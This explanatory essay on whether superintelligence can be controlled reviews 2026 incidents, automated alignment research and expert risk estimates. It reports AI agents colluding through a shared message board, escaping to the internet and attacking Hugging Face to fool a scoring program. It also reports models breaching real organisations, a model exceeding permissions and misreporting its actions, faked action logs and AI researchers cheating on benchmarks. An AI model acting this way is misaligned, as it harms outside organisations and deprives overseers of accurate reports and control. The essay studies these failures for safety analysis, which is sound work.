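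The automated researchers reduced all ten faults. The best methods closed 96% of the gap for cheating on tasks and 82% for deception, but only 26% for flattery. The gains carried over to a benchmark the researchers had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The improved models also did better in almost all the conversations in which an auditing program called Petri tried to provoke bad behaviour.

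Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. The automated researchers beat the best human idea for all seven faults that people worked on, taking 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the people 20%. The contest was less fair than that suggests, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the automated researchers could try around 150 methods and keep the best score, which was partly luck. Chen and colleagues decline to treat it as a direct comparison. Still, the automated researchers were far cheaper, at about $4 an hour each compared with $150 for a human.

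A smaller experiment is closer to the problem of superintelligence, because the helper was slightly less capable than the model it had to align. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. But the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the two models were close in ability. Sonnet was also trying to improve the same Petri scores that measured its success, so this result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations than the main experiment is.

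All of this concerns faults that researchers can already measure. Nobody has a benchmark for a fault that first appears in a more capable model. Some faults may show up only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow and expensive. Alignment research could then fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. The paper's experiments also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

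Chen and colleagues also found that the AI researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the researcher resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it copied the format of a benchmark into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheats became a winning method. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the model that confirmed the suspected cheating, so any blind spot could have affected both jobs. Chen and colleagues add that these AI researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring.

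How far people need to trust an AI helper depends on what they ask it to produce. If it produces a mathematical proof, they need to trust only the checker. If it produces a training method, they can try the method and measure the result, as this study did. But if it judges that a new superintelligence is safe, and nobody can check its reasoning, they have to trust the helper itself. Chen and colleagues cite a warning by Aleksandr Bowkis and co-authors that automated research is dangerous on such tasks because people may not notice the mistakes.

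Developers could test the helper by planting faults in other systems and seeing whether it reports them. That would catch an incompetent helper, but a deceptive one that could tell planted faults from real ones might report only the planted ones. So developers would still need a first helper that they have good reason to trust on other grounds. That could be easier than establishing trust in a superintelligence directly, because the first helper can be much weaker and people can restrict it to work they know how to check.

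### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, identify a problem that applies to every one of these routes. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving the probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The theory could be wrong, the model could leave something out, or somebody could have made an arithmetical mistake. If $A$ means that the argument is sound and $X$ is the disaster, the full probability is

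$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a safety case puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the case has a serious flaw, and the risk is 10% if it does. Then

$$P(X) = 0.000001 \times 0.999 + 0.1 \times 0.001 \approx 0.0001$$

The risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the figure in the safety case. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so lowering the safety case's figure to 1 in a billion would barely reduce the risk. Finding and removing flaws would help much more.

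The test case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano cited probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup> at an Oxford conference. Even if the physics is excellent, no human argument is anywhere near reliable enough to justify a number that small as an overall estimate of risk.

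A second argument helps if it can fail only for different reasons. Suppose two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, and either one, if sound, establishes the one-in-a-million figure. If the flaws are independent, both arguments fail once in a million cases, and the total risk falls back to roughly one in a million. But suppose both assume that the system behaves the same when nobody is testing it, and this assumption has a 1-in-2,000 chance of being false. That alone keeps the risk at about 1 in 20,000.

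A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw looks optimistic for superintelligence. Engineers have learned from decades of accidents how safety arguments for aircraft fail, but nobody has comparable experience with systems more capable than people. If the chance of a flaw were 1 in 10 and the other numbers stayed the same, the total risk would be about 1%.

The same correction applies to arguments for doom. Suppose an argument implies a 99% chance of extinction, but there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 10% if it is. The overall risk is then about 72%, which is much lower than 99% but still terrible.

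## What the failures of present systems show about future ones

Nobody has had to control a superintelligence, but in 2026 developers repeatedly failed to control much weaker systems. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company. Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into three organisations, and in September OpenAI shelved a model that did badly in alignment tests. Pessimists argue that if developers can't control these systems, they won't be able to control far stronger ones.

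### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's agents attacked it while taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. In each task, an agent has to use one particular flaw to get a secret piece of data called a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible because exploiting the flaw couldn't reveal the flag.

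Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, and their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. The agents all downloaded software from one shared server, and on 8 July some discovered that they could use it to leave one another messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work and took assignments from a few coordinators, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. They also used flaws in the server to get onto the internet, where they found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack that followed. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

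The agents did all this to cheat. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the correct flags. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed the scoring program would also check how they got the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that program. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

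Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote "task impossible, peers doing it" and carried on. A few refused, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical". But over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found only a handful that considered alerting a human and none that alerted one.

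OpenAI's choices made the attack much easier. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the safeguards it applies for customers. It had also connected supposedly isolated agents to a server with internet access, and it wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That claim may be too favourable, because the company improved its monitoring afterwards with this kind of behaviour in mind.

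Training had also encouraged the behaviour. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. During one of the training runs used to produce the model that led the attack, agents probed off-limits parts of their environment more and more often.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had plenty of warning. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the server, and staff then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were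 back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI didn't notice or stop the attack. Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, by which time agents were breaking into the company's own research systems. Staff connected the two incidents on 20 July.

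Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them. They had also agreed with OpenAI to leave the effectiveness of its safeguards out of the investigation, so they did not check OpenAI's claims about what better monitoring would have caught.

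### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found six where a Claude model had broken into a real organisation. The six runs affected three organisations in total.

Anthropic had told these models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environments, they were already online and didn't have to escape from anything. Their task was to break into a fictional target, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

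Each of the three models reacted differently to signs that its target was real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. It recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
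- A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. That is reasonable for the research model, which behaved better once it understood its situation, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued what it was doing after learning the truth about its situation.

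Anthropic found the breaches within two days of starting to look, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day. But the earliest breach dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the two victims it managed to reach had noticed it. Apart from the research model stopping on its own, the only safeguard that worked during the incidents was the public software registry's automatic removal of the malicious package.

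Models that get stuck could misbehave much more often than the overall rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. In two of the three incidents, the model turned to real systems only after it had trouble reaching the simulated target. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had a similar problem, since 93% of the tasks they discussed on their message board came from the 198 that no model had solved.

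### The model OpenAI held back

GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of the value of testing, because OpenAI found the problem before it released the model. On 28 September, the company said it had shelved its planned October launch. In tests, the model sometimes exceeded its permissions and gave users inaccurate accounts of its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

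The fault seems to lie in training rather than in a badly built test. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less "lazy" than earlier ones when a task got difficult, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against keeping the model within its limits. Persistence also mattered in July, when agents rarely gave up on tasks they couldn't do.

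Outsiders can't easily judge how serious the problem was. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but the original Wall Street Journal report didn't name the evaluations. The tests also caught the problem only because the model misbehaved while taking them. Transformer reports that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, is remarkably aware of being evaluated. A model with the same faults as GPT-6.1 Astra that was better at recognizing tests might have reached the public.

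### From these systems to superintelligence

Pessimists point out that OpenAI lost control of its agents for days. They argue that developers would also lose control of a superintelligence, because it would be far better at finding gaps in its safeguards. This conclusion follows only if methods of control don't improve fast enough to make up for the system's greater ability. Early steam boilers often exploded, but engineers went on to build much more powerful ones that rarely did.

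Pessimists can reply that boilers don't search for weak points in their own walls. OpenAI's agents did, and they took only a day to find a new way out after staff rebuilt the server. This is evidence for the added premise, though it comes from one company that didn't understand what it was repairing.

Many of the failures were ordinary mistakes. OpenAI owned monitors that it didn't run, and Anthropic could have checked whether its test machines were online. Developers failed to control their systems in these cases, but that doesn't show that control was impossible. This is reassuring about superintelligence only if developers stop making such mistakes or the mistakes stay survivable. OpenAI warns in its own report that a group of agents may find and exploit a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment, so the same mistake becomes more dangerous as systems improve. According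 to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI developers.

The other optimistic argument is that developers detected the failures and corrected them. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the July attack to strengthen its safeguards. It also added an alignment evaluation that could block GPT-6 Astra from internal use. Detection has also become faster. On 20 September, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes, whereas in July the alarm had come 11 days after agents reached the internet.

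That is a large improvement, but the September agent still got out after OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its defences. Staff also took about two and a half hours to stop the run. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert was in that category, they missed the target by about two hours.

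Optimists can also cite Anthropic's September system card, which rated the risk from misalignment as "low". METR's staff had agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But these ratings would be reassuring about a superintelligence only if the models are low-risk because they are well aligned, rather than because they are too weak to do much damage.

To conclude from successful corrections that a superintelligence could be controlled, optimists must also make an assumption: that failures will keep appearing while they are small enough to survive, and that the lessons will still work on stronger systems. Automated alignment research might help meet these conditions. Anyone who thinks safety has to work on the first critical attempt will doubt that the lessons will carry over.

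The mere fact that these incidents happened is only weak evidence that developers will fail to control superintelligence, because both sides could have expected them. Suppose someone thinks developers are equally likely to succeed or fail at controlling it. She also thinks incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening by now if developers are going to fail, and a 60% chance if they are going to succeed. The incidents should then raise her probability of failure from 50% to only 60%.

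Whether newer models behave better than older ones would be more informative, but the evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic's newest model was the only one of the three that stopped, though the company warns against concluding much from such a small, uncontrolled comparison. By contrast, Mint reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks through other organisations' software.

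Counting incidents won't reveal the trend if they become harder to detect. Suppose one model breaks its rules 1,000 times a year and overseers catch 99% of the violations. The next model breaks its rules only 100 times a year, but overseers catch only half. Recorded violations fall from 990 to 50, while missed violations rise from 10 to 50. Something like this could be happening with GPT-6 Astra, which received fewer flags than its predecessor but is also harder to monitor.

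The July agents were easy to understand by comparison, because they wrote out their plans. Although they worked hard to deceive the scoring program, Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' actions, but the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests. A system that was better at deception and had a reason to deceive its overseers could leave them far less evidence.

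A more capable system, however, might not have attacked Hugging Face. The agents did so partly because they misunderstood how the scoring program worked. A system that understood it might have simply submitted its flag. It would still have cheated, and OpenAI might have recorded a pass and never investigated.

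## When going ahead counts as a gamble

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reproduces a thread in which he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

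International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes more of the thread. Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives privately admit fears that they tone down for the press. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't understood what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first".

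Outsiders can't check what executives told him in private. But Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, quickly supported his account of what staff believe. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He added that the company was trying its best.

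In the loosest sense, a gamble is any choice that stakes something valuable on an uncertain outcome, such as crossing the road. But Coxon meant that the companies are irresponsibly staking everyone's lives, at odds that are either bad or unknown.

### Russian roulette with an unknown number of rounds

Hunt and Yampolskiy compared building even a "safer" superintelligence to playing Russian roulette with humanity, "but with a live round in almost every chamber". With the usual one round in six chambers, the player has about a 17% chance of dying, which rises to about 83% with five rounds. Hunt and Yampolskiy didn't calculate the number of rounds, but used it only to express how sure they are that nobody can control a superintelligence.

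Many economists follow Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished "risk", where people know the odds, from "uncertainty", where they don't. A Russian roulette player who knows that her revolver holds one round faces a risk. If somebody else loaded it and won't say how many rounds it holds, she faces uncertainty. People can also be ignorant of the possible outcomes, as she would be if she didn't know she was holding a gun.

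Superintelligence involves both uncertainty and ignorance. People can name some of the possible disasters, but nobody has well-founded odds for them, and the list may be incomplete. Such lists can easily omit even a foreseeable disaster. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking gives the example of *The Economist*'s guide to the year 2020, which came out in late 2019 and never mentioned a pandemic. Epidemiologists had warned of one for years.

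Not knowing the odds makes no difference to a Russian roulette player who has to fire at once. If she considers every number of rounds from zero to six equally likely, the average is three, so her chance of dying is 50%, the same as with a gun she knows holds three rounds. But not knowing matters a great deal if she can open the gun and count the rounds first, because counting could save her life only if she doesn't already know the number. Unknown odds are therefore a reason to find out more before playing, but not a reason for optimism or pessimism.

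If she survives a pull, spins the cylinder and prepares to fire again, her estimate of the risk should fall from 50% to about 28%, because her survival makes it more likely that the gun holds few rounds. With AI, only a system able to overpower people would count as a pull, and nobody has built one yet, so the models released so far are not pulls that humanity has survived.

The biggest difference from roulette is that AI developers can change the odds, lowering the risk by doing safety research or raising it by hurrying.

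### What the estimates are estimates of

People often quote experts' risk estimates side by side as if they all measured the same thing. Hubinger's and Max Tegmark's appear in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, and Geoffrey Hinton gave his to the BBC. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, explained his in the TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive described the risk without giving a percentage (Amodei, 2026).

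| Who | How likely | What might happen | When, and on what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI "could kill all humans" | Within the next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving | "about a 50% chance" | "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI | No end date, but the next two to 10 years decide it |
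| Max Tegmark | "way above 50%" | "we're going to lose control" | In the next few decades, if the race is "completely unfettered" |
| Dario Amodei | "very small", never zero | AI's risks generally, including misuse and loss of control | No date, but only "with the right choices" |

Tegmark's figure, which looks the most alarming, is for losing control if nobody restrains the race, and losing control needn't mean that everybody dies. Hinton was responding to a 10% figure already in the news, not one he had worked out himself, and he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". His answer and Hubinger's therefore shouldn't count as two independent estimates. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, but that is a vaguer outcome than extinction.

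Retellings also distort time spans. Hubinger spoke of the next decade, which runs to 2036, but the summary above the Los Angeles Times article says "this decade", which shortens the period by more than half. The period matters a lot to anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general abilities of humans. Someone who agreed with her could estimate a very low risk for the next ten years and still worry about the following fifty.

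The people who speak up may also be more worried than their colleagues. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, interviewed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they aren't representative.

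### Surveys and superforecasters

The best-known evidence about the wider field is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the respondents as people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences.

For one question, researchers estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and a mean of about 18%, which is higher because some researchers gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

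Only about a tenth of the 19,874 people invited replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The answers also came well before the incidents of 2026. Of the respondents, 34% wanted AI to develop faster over the next five years, 34% wanted it slower, and 29% preferred the current pace, so the results don't amount to a demand to stop.

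Many respondents worried more about other risks. Portfolio reports that 83% thought AI-generated misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. This is consistent with the 10% figure, because someone can take an unlikely disaster seriously and still worry more about a likely one.

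Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, have been much less worried. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions an estimate from a Forecasting Research Institute tournament that the chance of extinction from AI this century is near 3%. That was the median among the AI specialists who took part in 2022, while the superforecasters' median was about 0.4%.

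The gap between these forecasters and Hubinger is wider than it looks, because his figure covers a much shorter period. If a 3% risk were spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, it would come to about 0.4% per decade, one twenty-fifth of 10%. But the risk probably isn't spread evenly, since much of it may come when somebody first builds a superintelligence.

The superforecasters may also have changed their minds. In spring 2026, they expected faster progress than the experts on one important measure, AI's success at eight-hour software tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports 2028 as their median date for an 80% success rate and 2030 as the experts'. Someone who expects powerful AI sooner has less reason to think that nothing terrible could happen for decades, but may still trust people to control it.

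Other surveys ask about much smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 risks and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. A million deaths would be horrific, but more than 99.9% of humanity would still be alive. Other survey questions are vaguer. Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether a self-improving AI could plausibly pose a "major risk" to humanity within five years, and 30% found this very plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

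### Irving's case for acting before the disputes are settled

Irving doesn't think that safe superintelligence is impossible. In TIME's *Geoffrey Irving*, a profile from 2024, he called alignment a solvable problem but said that progress on it was slow compared with progress in AI's abilities. His 2026 essay argues roughly as follows:

1. Whether people survive depends on what AI becomes able to do, on its motivations, and on what people do.
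2. Experts still disagree about some of the most basic questions here.
3. Nobody should expect them to settle these questions until it is too late to change course.
4. People's actions over the next two to 10 years will determine the outcome.
5. So people have to act without waiting for agreement, and they should pause AI development now.

Irving uses his 50% to express how much remains unresolved, and says he isn't claiming precision. It differs from the 50% of a fair coin toss, which more study wouldn't change. If he had two theories about advanced AI, one implying a 90% chance of extinction and the other 10%, and couldn't tell which was right, his overall figure would be 50%. But he would expect that figure to change a lot if he learned more.

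The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Some disputes are settled in time. Before July 2026, people could reasonably doubt that AI agents would organise an attack on an outside company without orders, but they no longer can. Lessons from weaker systems may not apply to a superintelligence, though, and if the only way to find out is to build one, the answer could come too late.

This alone doesn't show that people should pause. Going ahead and pausing are both decisions made under uncertainty, and either could be a mistake. Irving also needs the premise that wrongly going ahead would be worse, or harder to undo, than wrongly pausing. That is true if going ahead causes extinction, which, unlike a pause, can't be reversed. Defenders of going ahead reply that delay also does permanent harm, such as the deaths of people whom AI-developed medicines would have saved.

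A pause would also need to achieve something, and it couldn't settle the disputes if doing so requires building a superintelligence. But if alignment is solvable, as Irving believes, researchers could still use the time to develop methods that would work whichever side turned out to be right.

### Numbers without an empirical basis

Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that predictions of doom aren't scientific. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because thousands of houses burn down every year. There are no past superintelligences to count, and nobody could check a prediction of human extinction after it came true.

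The spread of opinion supports her. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100% in one survey that used the AI Impacts question. The paper's researchers put the same question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and the models gave about 10%. This doesn't corroborate the human figure, because the models learned from human writing, including a great deal about this subject.

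Researchers' forecasts can also depend heavily on wording. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave it an even chance by 2042. When asked when AI could fully automate every occupation, they put the date at 2098. The two questions aren't identical, but it's hard to see why the answers should be 56 years apart.

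The extinction figures have held up better. The 2023 round drew criticism, including a Scientific American piece headlined *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts replied in its *FAQ* that it had asked about extinction or something similar in four different ways. The median was 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the other, so the result didn't depend on one particular wording, at least within that range. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and people may choose 5% or 10% because it's a round number for "unlikely but worrying".

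Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, objects that designing a virus would not be enough for an AI to wipe out humanity. Somebody or something would also have to make the virus, adding every ingredient in the right order and at the right temperature, and then spread it. He thinks the attempt would probably fail. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answers that a clever enough AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Nate Soares suggests it could use an automated laboratory.

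This argument is partly about facts that people can investigate. Experimenters can measure how much AI helps someone with laboratory work, and anyone can count the automated laboratories and check their security. The answers should move people's estimates, even though no experiment can directly test the claim that everyone will die. People can also check forecasters' accuracy on questions that will be settled sooner. Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, which carries an analysis by Bloomberg, explains that the Forecasting Research Institute collects specific predictions about AI and later measures their accuracy. A good record on those questions would be some reason to trust a forecaster on extinction, but not a strong one, since the questions are so different.

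Khlaaf is right that nobody should treat 10% as a measurement, but her objection applies to low estimates too. Amodei's "very small" has no better track record than Irving's 50%, and leaving the number out doesn't make the risk zero. Someone who rejects all the figures is left with uncertainty in Knight's sense, where the odds are unknown, and a developer who goes ahead anyway is still gambling.

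### Dice that developers can load

Amodei rejects the comparison with gambling altogether, because he thinks the risk depends on what people do. He recalls that when he first worked in the field, some people imagined building AI as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, people can train a model carefully or carelessly, learn to see what it is doing inside, and hold it back if something looks wrong. Well-built AI would also help people defend themselves against AI that others built badly.

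He is right that the odds aren't fixed. IDM reports that the experts who assessed the 24 risks estimated that cost-effective precautions would lower every one, though five would stay above 10%. But the people making the accusation mostly agree with him. Irving expects human actions to decide the outcome, and Tegmark's figure is for an unfettered race. Coxon called the companies irresponsible, so he presumably thinks their actions matter too.

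A choice can also be a gamble even if the person making it can change the odds. A surgeon can improve her patients' chances by practising, but she still risks their lives when she operates. If a developer's good choices cut the chance of extinction from 20% to 2%, everyone still faces a 2% chance of dying. The developer is more responsible for the result than a dice player would be, because it had some control over the odds.

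Amodei's argument therefore makes the gamble smaller without removing it. The size of the risk does matter, since nobody would accuse him of gambling if it were one in a billion. But Amodei calls the risk "very small" on the condition that people make the right choices, and in the same essay he writes that AI developers need to slow down to get through this stage safely. If he is right about that, his low estimate doesn't describe the course the industry was on when he wrote.

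Anthropic also makes only some of the choices. Suppose four companies are each going to build a superintelligence, and each project has an independent 10% chance of killing everyone. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$$

If one company cuts its own risk to 1%, the total falls only to about 28%. If all four do so, it falls to about 4%. Amodei's answer is a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company's methods spread because rivals copy them and because employees and customers prefer responsible companies. In this example, most of the benefit of one company's care depends on whether its methods spread.

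### Five marks of an unmanaged risk

A gamble can be reckless even when the odds are known exactly, as they are in Russian roulette. It can also be responsible when the odds are unclear. Doctors who give a new drug to people for the first time don't know exactly how dangerous it is, but they start with small doses, stop if volunteers fall ill, and answer to an ethics committee.

The difference lies in how people manage the risk. A risk is unmanaged to the extent that nobody has estimated it, nobody has stated how much would be too much, the safeguards are inadequate, nobody can stop, and nobody is answerable for accepting it. We can use these five marks to judge much of Coxon's charge without first settling whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%.

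**No leading developer seems to have published a probability that its plans for superintelligence will end in extinction.** Individual employees have given estimates, and Anthropic has rated the risk from misalignment in its existing models as "low". A good estimate may not be possible yet. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that no existing technique gave quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced general-purpose AI. In September 2026, two Oxford researchers were still calling for better ways to measure it (Osborne and Barez, *Flying blind into the AI age*, 2026).

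**No stated limit.** AI companies have set thresholds for what a model can do before they add safeguards, but they haven't set a limit on the chance of killing people, as many other dangerous industries have. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a real commitment, but a company could keep it and still build a model that it thought had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, as long as it believed that safe AI was possible.

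**No adequate safeguard.** OpenAI has admitted that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, and the layers of containment and monitoring it uses instead have failed several times on present models. The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, says the industry has convinced itself that it can work out how to control superintelligence "on the fly", and concludes that there is "no remotely adequate plan". That may undervalue recent work on safety cases and automated alignment research, but that work hasn't yet produced a method that anyone has good reason to trust with a superintelligence.

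**No way to stop.** The companies have their strongest case on this criterion. OpenAI has paused training more than once and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so a developer can stop its own project, at least for a while. But someone playing Russian roulette can also stop, so being able to stop doesn't mean that going ahead isn't a gamble. No single company can stop its competitors, and nobody has shown that people could switch off a superintelligence that was already running.

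Going ahead counts as a gamble when nobody is answerable for the risk. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged that AI users and the general public were most vulnerable to AI's risks, and that developers and governments were most responsible for dealing with them. The public can't easily hold developers to that responsibility if they do their riskiest work in private. Yoshua Bengio and Charlotte Stix warned about such internal development in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (2025). Ordinary accountability also comes after the event, when courts award damages and voters remove ministers. Extinction would leave no courts or voters, so somebody would have to answer for the risk before taking it.

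## How much risk is acceptable, and who may accept it

Regulators set numerical limits on risk in advance for some dangerous industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. American aviation guidance says that failures which would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet that flew ten million hours a year could expect one such failure per century. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a plant's risk unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year, and "broadly acceptable" if the chance is below one in a million. Between those limits, the operator has to make the risk as low as is reasonably practicable.

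The British lines are easy to apply to human extinction, because each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. A 10% chance of extinction over a decade is about 1% a year, which is a hundred times the level that British regulators call unacceptable. The superforecasters' 2022 median for extinction from AI was much lower, about 0.4% by 2100. Spread evenly, that is roughly 1 in 20,000 a year. This is below the upper line but 50 times the lower one, so a nuclear operator would have to keep working to reduce a risk of that size.

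### Expected deaths

These limits concern the risk to one person, so they ignore how many people would die at once. The expected number of deaths is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 10% chance of killing everyone means 820 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance means 8,200. The chance would have to be under about 1 in 8 billion for the expected number to fall below one.

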